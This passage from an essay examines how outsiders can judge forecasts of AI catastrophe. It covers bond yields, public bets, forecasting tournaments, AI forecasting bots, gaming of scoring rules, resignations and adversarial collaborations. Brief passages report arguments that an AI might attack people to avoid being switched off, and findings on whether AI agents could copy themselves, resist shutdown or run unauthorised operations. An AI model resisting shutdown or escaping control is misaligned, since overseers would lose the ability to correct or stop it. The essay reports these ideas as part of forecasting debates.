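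Some critics doubt that investors would act on such beliefs. An investor who expects AI soon can bet on rising interest rates, but if other investors notice only at the last moment, the bet will pay off when everyone is dead or so rich that the money no longer matters. Investors who expect AI soon might spend more instead, and there may be too few of them to move the market. Chow and his co-authors reply with evidence that individuals do respond to a shorter life expectancy. For example, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. This evidence supports the theory about individuals, but not the claim that bond traders have judged AI correctly.

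Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) questions whether expected growth must raise interest rates, since the effect may depend on the kind of growth. If AI makes possible new goods that people badly want, such as a longer life, they might save more to afford them. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), by contrast, models households whose share of the AI workforce will depend on their wealth when the technology arrives. Even moderate assumptions then imply much higher interest rates beforehand. In that model, low rates would be stronger evidence that investors do not expect transformative AI.

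The most direct evidence does not fit the simple theory. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) compared US bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released new models. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

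In the standard model, this would mean that investors responded to good news about AI by expecting slower consumption growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. There are other explanations. AI profits may go mainly to wealthy people who save a lot and buy safe bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that faster growth would raise tax revenue and make government debt safer, so lenders would accept less interest. Andrews and Farboodi cannot tell which explanation is right. They add that a single explanation is harder to find because *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell after companies released closed models but rose after they released models that anyone could download.

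Real interest rates have risen substantially since the original argument. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) gives the rate for 2 December 2026. If AI risk alone had caused the increase from 1.6 percent, it would correspond to about a 12 percent chance of extinction within ten years. But the formula also gives 2.91 percent for ordinary growth of 1.9 percent a year.

AI may have raised interest rates even if no one expected it to be transformative. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) links the rise to heavy borrowing by both AI companies and governments. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) attributes it to government deficits, because long-term yields barely moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November. But three weeks earlier, yields had dropped despite bad news about inflation, during what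 *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) calls an AI scare.

In a longer study, *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) estimate that the long-run real interest rate has risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020, but they found little sign that AI news explains the rise. The rate's movements in the three days around each major AI release added up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government budgets explained only about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

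Managers of the largest technology companies, unlike bond investors, appear to be betting on very fast growth. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice that in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Bond investors as a group do not seem to expect explosive growth or extinction within the next decade, but bond prices cannot rule out a 5 or 10 percent chance.

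### How people game bets

The simplest way to gain credibility from a bet with little risk is to keep the stake small. A professional who loses $200 over 13 years loses little besides some pride. An onlooker should compare the stake with the bettor's wealth and with what the bettor gains from holding the opinion, such as book sales, donations or a rise in the value of company shares.

A challenge can also bring publicity without becoming a bet. In June 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus publicly dared Musk to back his optimism about AI with a $500,000 bet (*Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*). Two years later the offer grew to $10 million, most of it from another investor (Marcus, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*). Musk did not accept. This is weak evidence that he doubted his own forecast, since a busy billionaire has other reasons to ignore a challenge.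 Marcus would probably have won, because Musk forecast that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* rates that forecast as mostly false.

The choice of opponent matters too. A sceptic can easily win a bet against an enthusiast who has set an absurdly early date, but the win is no evidence against more careful forecasts. Colbourn thought his own €10,000 bet would have sent a stronger signal if his opponent had come from outside effective altruism and had not been worried about AI. Two people from the same community may also give each other easier terms.

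Finally, people who lose bets can keep quiet about them. If someone makes 20 even bets by tossing a coin and mentions only the wins, the public will see about ten wins and no losses. Offers that nobody accepts are even easier to forget. *2025 in AI predictions* also records that the programmer Victor Taelin said he would bet up to $100,000 that his own project would achieve general AI by the end of 2025, which it did not.

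Even an accurate record of wins can mislead. Someone who makes ten bets, each with a 95 percent chance of winning, will win all ten about 60 percent of the time, but such bets still lose money on average if the odds are poor. The total profit or loss on all of a person's bets, at the odds they accepted, is a better measure, but an outsider can calculate it only if the bettor publishes the full list.

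## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Bettors can choose weak opponents, easy questions and which results to mention. A forecasting tournament removes most of these choices, because the organisers set the same questions for everyone and keep and score every forecast. Nobody can judge a hit rate without knowing how hard the questions were. As Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, even a perfect record means little if the questions are like whether the sun will rise tomorrow. But when everyone answers the same questions, an outsider can compare their scores.

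### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest tournament on existential risk ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, some of them superforecasters and the rest specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Over four stages, they made forecasts and then refined them in teams, which wrote up the main arguments on each side. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy.

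Participants could not wait until 2100 for their scores, so for dates after 2030 each person gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The organisers scored the second prediction, a method they call reciprocal scoring.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert saw a 6 percent chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1 percent. They disagreed most about AI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

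| What AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only 8 times for 2100, which suggests that the groups disagreed partly about how soon AI would become dangerous. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' estimate was still six times as high, so most of the disagreement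 was about what such AI would do.

Sceptical participants argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. Worried participants replied that an AI might attack first to avoid being switched off, that it could choose among many methods, and that it might need to succeed only once.

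The two groups agreed more about what to do. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both gave AI the largest share.

Participants had four months of discussion and were offered money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views when a result was unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

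Some participants blamed the format. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then he had forgotten the details. He also said that his team was a dozen people, most of them with anonymous usernames. Another commenter noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

Reciprocal scoring seemed to favour the sceptics. Among the fifth of AI experts with the best reciprocal scores, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent among all the AI experts. But that fifth was only five people. The superforecasters scored better than the experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar suggests this may only mean they are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. If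 everyone in a tournament shared a mistaken belief, people could get excellent reciprocal scores by predicting that the others held it.

### Who was right by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. Four of the questions concerned AI's performance on tests, and the table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened:

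| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four questions were not independent, since anyone who underestimated the progress of language models in general would have missed all four. If they had been independent, these results would multiply the odds in favour of the experts' view of AI by about 65. If they amount to only one independent test, the odds should shift by a factor of 2 to 4.

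The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by a factor of 60, and the superforecasters by a factor of 32. Specialists in both fields expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them look more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

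Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Even the median forecasts did not beat the trend formula.

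The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about things that change slowly. A forecaster who always predicts no change can therefore build a respectable record, but would give extinction a probability of zero even in the year it happened.

The institute also looked for a link between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-range risk, but the correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants gave neither consistently low nor consistently high estimates of the risk from AI. Consistently low estimates would have given outsiders some reason to lower their own. With only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on the scores, so a weak link could still exist.

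The lack of a link matters to anyone who must choose between the two groups' figures. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic study of whether faster science is worth its dangers, derives yearly extinction risks from the tournament. The risk based on the experts' forecasts is 143 times the risk based on the superforecasters'. Its author preferred the superforecasters' figure but acknowledged that the choice could plausibly affect whether faster science is desirable.

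A good short-range record therefore doesn't show whether an estimate of catastrophe is right or wrong, but it does show that a person can handle probabilities sensibly, which is a reason to listen to their arguments. Both sides can also find accomplished forecasters who agree with them. One commenter on the announcement said that Samotsvety, a forecasting group with strong results in other contests, gave a higher risk of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster, though he conceded that he had noticed only a few such cases and might have been looking for them.

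More of the questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent. In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in two groups. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. The groups worked together to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most.

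### An expert panel that repeats its questions

A tournament held in 2022 cannot show how opinions have changed since. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, which also includes superforecasters and members of the public, answers new questions every few months. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the results of the ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

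The organisers asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of people die within five years. Participants answered once on the assumption of slow progress up to 2030, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and once for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
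|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

At least one of these two conditional forecasts will be void, because its scenario will not occur. Combining them into a single figure would also require the probability of rapid progress, which LEAP's disputed question about scenarios did not measure. If the risk under moderate progress falls between the two forecasts, the overall figure for 2100 should be between 2 and 10 percent.

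The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 12 percent chance of a catastrophe of the same size, and their forecast did not assume rapid AI progress. LEAP's experts were therefore less worried, even though AI had in the meantime advanced much faster than forecasters expected. The most likely explanation is that the two groups had different members. About 42 percent of all the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

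LEAP also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance and the median superforecaster 70 percent, while the public gave 35 percent. So the superforecasters are not simply optimists about AI. Experts and superforecasters both think that such a disaster, if it happens, is equally likely to come before or after 2035, which implies a chance of roughly one in three by then. These forecasts can be checked much sooner than the ones about 2100.

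Even a carefully worded question can miss the event people had in mind. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most advanced models. The order did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

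Readers who see only a summary can also misunderstand the results. In February 2026 the institute published LEAP's fifth round, which asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting systems. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2033. A blog post summarising the results called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

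Good Judgment, the company that certifies superforecasters and sells their forecasts, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that many who gave early dates also thought such a win would mean little. These forecasters said the test favours questions with plenty of data, such as weather and share prices, and that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually pass by chance. The full report included these caveats, but the post left them out. The complaint is fair, though the post did say that the milestone's significance was debated, and Good Judgment has a commercial interest in how the milestone is interpreted.

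### Machines that forecast as well as professionals

Since 2024, Metaculus has run contests between AI bots and professional forecasters, whose answers it hides from the bots to prevent copying. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat a team of the best bots by about 20 points per question. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that their lead had shrunk to 1.25 points over 99 questions, too small to distinguish from luck. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead was 0.26 points by summer. Professionals still took the top four places when everyone competed individually.

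*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 bots also held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to everyone. A year earlier, de Neufville had thought that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with a company that makes forecasting bots.

The comparison with superforecasters is less direct. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. But the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, on different questions, and the institute warned that the statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely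 alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams.

Some bots may also be using other people's forecasts. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and entrants can see the platform's probability from ten days before the deadline. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that a bot that only submitted this number would score about 71, on a scale where answering 50 percent every time scores 50. The institute's test models scored 68 when they could see the number and 51.5 when they could not. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the number they had been shown, and none clearly beat it after he corrected for the number of tests. The superforecasters and the best AI system scored about 5 points higher than copying the number would, but they had also seen it.

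A group with no forecasting skill can therefore obtain a good record cheaply. Alexander asked an AI service for the chance that colds and similar infections in the United States will halve by 2040. For $8, it produced an estimate of 7 percent in five minutes, citing 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. At $8 each, 100 forecasts would cost $800. A group could also adapt free software. The best bot with public code came 11th out of 173 in the spring contest.

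A belief movement could let a machine forecast elections and interest rates, publish the excellent scores, and then announce a probability of catastrophe that its leaders chose themselves. The machine's forecasts would still be accurate and useful, but they would not show that the group has good judgement. An outsider should ask whether the same method produced both the scored forecasts and the probability of catastrophe. Even if it did, the machine's estimate of catastrophe would be as untested as a person's. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that researchers still have to find out how far the success of AI forecasters extends to less traditional questions, such as conditional ones.

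Outsiders can test a group's forecasting record more strictly by running a cheap bot on the same questions, provided the bot cannot look up the results. If the group's forecasts are no better than the bot's, its record is no evidence of special insight.

### How to game a track record

Forecasters who can choose their questions can improve their scores without becoming more accurate. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proves this for the Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose a forecaster has an average score of 0.09 (0.1 × 0.9). If the forecaster correctly gives an event a 30 percent chance, the expected score is 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7), which would make the average worse. To protect the average, this forecaster should skip every question whose probability is between 10 and 90 percent, though those are often the questions on which people most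 need help.

Organisers can discourage forecasters from skipping questions by ranking them on their total score or by penalising unanswered questions. In Metaculus's spring contest, one bot's average would have put it in the top five, but it had answered only 51 of the 297 questions and finished 41st. ForecastBench requires systems to answer at least 95 percent of the questions and enters a forecast of 50 percent for the rest. Someone who quotes only an average score may be hiding how many questions they skipped.

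Forecasters can also exploit comparisons with rivals. Sempere and Lawsen describe how someone could make their main account look better by opening extra accounts and making bad forecasts with them. They also thought that, under the rules of the time, a new user could have reached the top 100 on Metaculus within months by copying the crowd's forecast on every question.

Prizes for the winner alone encourage contestants to take big risks instead of reporting what they believe (*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) proposes better rules). In a contest to forecast ten fair coin tosses, an honest forecaster says 50 percent each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. If 1,000 others answer 0 or 100 percent at random on each question, there is a 62 percent chance that at least one of them gets a perfect score, wins the prize and appears highly skilled. A group can create the same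 impression by entering many bots and publicising only the best one.

Finally, people can borrow the prestige of a title. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, stresses that "Superforecaster" is a registered trademark of his company, Good Judgment. Candidates have to forecast at least 100 questions on its public site before it will consider certifying them, and Metaculus's professionals are not superforecasters in this sense. Alexander uses "AI superforecaster" for any AI adapted to forecast well. Good Judgment profits from keeping the title scarce, but Hatch is right that a reader could take Alexander's phrase to mean that these AIs had passed the same test.

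The official title has weaknesses too. Sempere and Lawsen showed in 2021 that the scoring rule on Good Judgment's public site sometimes allowed forecasters to improve their expected score by overstating a probability. Even with a perfect scoring rule, the title would mainly reflect accuracy on questions that resolve within about two years.

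## Which markers are hardest to fake

Earning the title of superforecaster is harder than signing a petition. The table ranks the markers by how hard they are to display for someone whose claim is wrong, even if that person sincerely believes it. A marker doesn't rank higher just because it is expensive, which is consistent with *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*.

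| Marker | Does a false display cost more than a true one? | Can an outsider verify it? | Does it track accuracy or sincerity? | Does it work for an event that can happen only once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored record on questions set by others | Yes, errors lower the score | Yes, if every forecast is public | Accuracy | Only through nearer events |
| Test designed with opponents | Yes, opponents look for tricks | Mostly | Accuracy | Only through nearer events |
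| Conditions for changing one's mind, stated in advance | Yes, once someone meets them | Yes, if the wording is precise | Accuracy, after the date | Only through nearer events |
| Large public bet | Yes | Yes | Accuracy | Only through nearer events |
| Agreement from outside the movement | Somewhat | Partly, since people can hide ties | Some of both | Yes |
| Payments to critics | Somewhat, since more errors cost more | Partly | Accuracy of the work | Yes |
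| Published corrections | A little | Yes | Accuracy of the work | Yes |
| Credential or peer-reviewed paper | Yes, if the examiners are independent | Yes | Competence in one subject | Weakly |
| Published model | Only if someone checks it | With expertise | Accuracy of the work | Yes |
| Statement against interest | For liars, but not for the mistaken | Partly | Mostly sincerity | Yes |
| Resignation or forfeited pay | For liars, but not for the mistaken | Partly | Sincerity | Yes |
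| Signature list | Barely | Partly | Sincerity | Yes |
| Stated probability | Not until someone scores it | No | Sincerity at most | No |
| Vague hedge | No | No | Neither | No |

No marker does well in every column. The markers that best track accuracy require events with known outcomes, and we would learn the outcome of a catastrophe too late for it to be useful.

A scored record of forecasts is the hardest marker to fake because a poor forecaster cannot hide the misses, but it supports a claim only if the forecaster used the same method to reach that claim. Bets are easier to fake because the bettor chooses the question and the opponent.

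A doctorate is hard to get without learning the subject, but its holder can use it to support almost any claim. Peer review is a serious obstacle only if the journal would also print the opposite result. A careless modeller faces no consequences for publishing a model until somebody reads the code, and signing a petition takes a minute whether or not the signer is right. Stated probabilities and vague hedges are the easiest to fake because anyone can produce them, though somebody may eventually score a probability that comes with a date.

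Agreement from outside a movement ranks fairly high because outsiders are less likely to share its errors. In the 2022 tournament, sceptical superforecasters still gave AI the largest share of an imaginary research budget. Their answer is better evidence that the risk deserves study than the same answer from people who already study it. But a movement can search for outsiders who agree with it. If 1 percent of 10,000 unconnected scientists accept a false claim, the movement has 100 to choose from and needs to publicise only ten. Outsiders' agreement is much more informative when whoever chose them did not yet know their opinions.

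### Conditions, corrections and paid critics

People can say in advance what would change their minds. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters and produced 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views of AI risk.

An honest condition has to work in both directions. Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a 20 percent chance, thinks a planned safety test has a 25 percent chance of going badly, and says a bad result would raise their estimate to 35 percent. Their estimate after a good result, x, must then satisfy:

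0.20 = (0.25 × 0.35) + (0.75 × x)

This gives x = 0.15, so a good result should lower their estimate to 15 percent. Someone who would raise it after a bad result but keep it at 20 percent after a good one is not treating the test as evidence.

The easiest way to game this marker is to name a condition that nobody expects to be met, because that risks nothing. For example, a sceptic might promise to worry once AI has killed a million people, or a worried person might promise to relax once someone proves mathematically that AI is safe.

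Corrections are easier to make than promises of this kind, and a group can publicize small corrections while leaving its central error uncorrected. Corrections can also serve as a defence. In a reply about its grading of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project admitted that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, but added that this overestimate arguably made the scenario's grades unfairly harsh.

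The direction of corrections also helps show whether a forecaster is responding to evidence. If onlookers can predict which way a forecaster's next revision will go, the forecaster should already have made it. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had given later dates than the scenario's authors, shows that three of those authors moved towards its position during 2025 and that two of them moved back towards earlier dates in early 2026. We would expect people who respond to evidence to revise in both directions, although people who follow the mood around them could do so too. The AI Futures Project says in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it intends to revise its forecasts regularly, which makes it harder to publish only the convenient revisions.

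Paying critics for each error they find has roughly the right effect, because it costs a team more the more errors it has made. At $500 an error, the rate the AI Futures Project paid, a team with 2 serious errors would owe $1,000 and a team with 20 would owe $10,000. But a group that judges the complaints itself can reject the damaging ones, and $500 is too little to pay for weeks of reading code. A larger prize with an outside judge would be more convincing.

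### Speaking against one's interest, and resigning

Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic in September 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not cancel the shares.

Giving up pay to resign in protest is evidence that an employee is sincere, but not that the employee is right. If an AI company has 5,000 employees and 2 percent of them believe catastrophe is near, 100 people have a reason to resign in protest whether or not the danger is real. A departing employee may also reveal important facts about the company's models, but other people still have to check those facts, however much pay the employee gave up.

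Even sincere conviction can come from a person's role. In *Bad Beliefs*, Gadsby describes an experiment in which people prepared to defend or prosecute a fictional man accused of embezzlement. The defenders came to think better of him, although they had no more evidence than the prosecutors. Campaigners against AI and employees who promote it could both persuade themselves this way.

Resignations are also easy to cherry-pick. The Associated Press' *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) mentions earlier high-profile departures over safety at Anthropic and OpenAI, but the public rarely hears about colleagues who saw the same evidence and stayed. Someone who was leaving anyway can cite safety as the reason, and may then get a book contract or a well-funded campaign job.

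A statement against interest ranks slightly higher because it sometimes concerns a fact that the speaker is in a position to know. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science, the research on making AI systems do what people intend. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he replied to Coxon's post, saying that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger would probably know whether his employer had a plan and had little to gain by saying it had none, so his reply is good evidence that there was no plan. His agreement that the companies are gambling with people's lives is a forecast, and the reply mainly shows that he believes it.

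Such statements can require less sacrifice than they seem to. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that key staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. If several employees can do this and keep their jobs, their employer presumably tolerates it. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in the same week. A slowdown could cost those companies money, but one that applied to everyone might also protect them from smaller rivals, and talk of dangerously powerful products may impress investors.

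### Opponents who design the test together

*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, defines an adversarial collaboration as one in which scientists who disagree jointly design a decisive test. Each side has a reason to reject a test that the other side cannot lose. For example, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025) used two preregistered studies with 6,181 participants to test three hypotheses about whether political ideology affects how well people revise their beliefs in response to evidence.

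Few participants in adversarial collaborations abandon their theories afterwards. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of the scholars surveyed said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. Some scholars said they had learned when each side's idea holds.

The follow-up project to the 2022 tournament was an adversarial collaboration too, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how it worked over eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The 11 worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the work and the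 median worried participant 31. They read background material, debated online and on video calls, and summarised each other's arguments. The groups' median answers were:

| | Sceptical group | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (first forecast) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (final forecast) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
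| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The groups summarised each other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably does not explain the gap. They mostly agreed that very capable AI was coming, but their estimates of when it would take over from people differed by four centuries. Many participants who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered theirs, three cited political responses to AI.

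Participants and organisers also proposed about 250 questions that could change people's minds, most of them resolving by 2030. The institute expected one of the best to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The sceptics' low estimates limited how large an effect anyone could expect. A person who gives a catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance cannot, without contradicting themselves, expect more than a 10 percent chance of ever raising that estimate to 1 percent.

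One of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The worried group's median was 25 percent and the sceptics' was 1 percent. If there is such a finding, an onlooker who had trusted both groups equally should give the worried group 25 times as much weight as the sceptics. If there is not, the sceptics should get only 1.3 times as much weight as the worried group (0.99 ÷ 0.75). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside leading companies could plausibly have started a small unauthorised operation but could not have protected it from a serious effort to shut it down, which does not settle the question.

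A commenter on the institute's post thought the result counted against the worried group, because superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates and still did not. This is some evidence that the worried group's arguments are weak. However, the organisers had chosen sceptics who already put the risk of extinction below 1 percent, so they were harder to persuade than typical superforecasters. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds, so the 11 opinions in each group probably amount to far fewer independent ones.

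A movement could game this method by choosing a weak opponent, or by calling the test irrelevant after losing. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* proposes that rival schools stake their reputations on the results beforehand, with scorecards that encourage them to honour the bets.

### Whether novices can apply these tests

Levy, who doubts that novices can apply such tests, goes through them one by one.

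Independence, for example, is hard for a novice to judge. Scientists have to rely on one another, and a biologist who accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust is doing nothing wrong. A novice would need to know how much reliance is healthy, which differs between fields such as glaciology and computational linguistics. When climate contrarians call the scientific consensus groupthink, an outsider cannot easily tell whether scientists agree too readily.

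Track records can be similarly hard for novices to judge. A driver can tell that new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Experts still disagree about whether lockdowns during the Covid-19 pandemic did more good than harm, so novices can hardly use that episode to grade those experts. Levy adds that when a track record is easy to judge, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute.

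Both sides of a lasting dispute usually have credentials. Frederick Seitz, for example, used his to support the Oregon Petition. *Misplaced trust in expertise* lists Luc Montagnier, a Nobel laureate, and Robert Malone, who did pioneering research on mRNA vaccines, among those who promoted false beliefs about Covid-19 vaccines. It calls qualified people who systematically give unreliable advice "rogue experts", and suggests they may be the most dangerous trap for novices.

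Levy thinks people use such criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a dissident institute will trust the winner of its prize, just as someone who trusts universities will trust a professor.

In *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, Simpson and Handfield (2025) respond to a related argument from one of Levy's books. They imagine a cult leader who predicts the world will end on a certain date and, when it doesn't, uses complicated astronomy to explain why the end will come a year later. A follower who cannot check the astronomy can still see that the date has passed and the story has changed. Gadsby, replying to the same book, thinks people can often judge a community's norms even when they cannot judge its experts. For example, the message board 4chan, a source of several conspiracy theories, warned that only a fool would take its posts as fact. Similarly, anyone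 can read the Creation Research Society's statement of belief without knowing any geology.

These replies work well when a movement's predicted date has failed or its members must accept a creed. They help less with AI catastrophe, because careful people on both sides avoid predicting near dates and have no creed to sign. Levy is probably right that the disputes that last are the ones without a clear record.

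Institutions could do some of the checking instead. Levy compares the problem to trade between strangers. As societies grew, buyers could no longer rely on a seller's personal reputation, and trade associations and stock exchanges partly took its place. He wants similar institutions to make reliable sources easier to recognise. Simpson and Handfield point out that somebody would then have to decide which sources deserve recognition without deferring to authority. The checkers need not be specialists in the field, but they must be able to spot conflicts of interest and faulty methods. Outsiders could test the checkers on easy cases first, for example by recalculating a few of the forecasting scores they publish.

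### Scoring a warning and a reassurance

Suppose a campaign group says there is a 30 percent chance that AI will kill at least a million people before 2040, and an institute funded by an AI company puts the chance below 0.1 percent. Both sources are invented, and the likelihood ratios below are illustrative. An outsider starts by giving each source a 20 percent chance of being reliable, or odds of 1 to 4.

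| Source | Marker | Counted separately | Shared causes counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign group | Stated probability | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| | Open letter and reports from two allied institutes, all based on the group's own study | 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 | 1.5 |
| | Founder gave up shares to leave an AI company | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| | Test results, named in advance, that would make the group halve its estimate | 1.6 | 1.6 |
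| | **Combined ratio** | **7.7** | **3.4** |
| | **Chance that the source is reliable** | **66%** | **46%** |
| Company-funded institute | Stated probability | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| | Published model | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| | Payments to critics and published corrections, both from one review | 1.6 × 1.6 | 1.6 |
| | Endorsements from three professors, all paid advisers to the company | 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 | 1.5 |
| | **Combined ratio** | **11.4** | **3.2** |
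| | **Chance that the source is reliable** | **74%** | **44%** |

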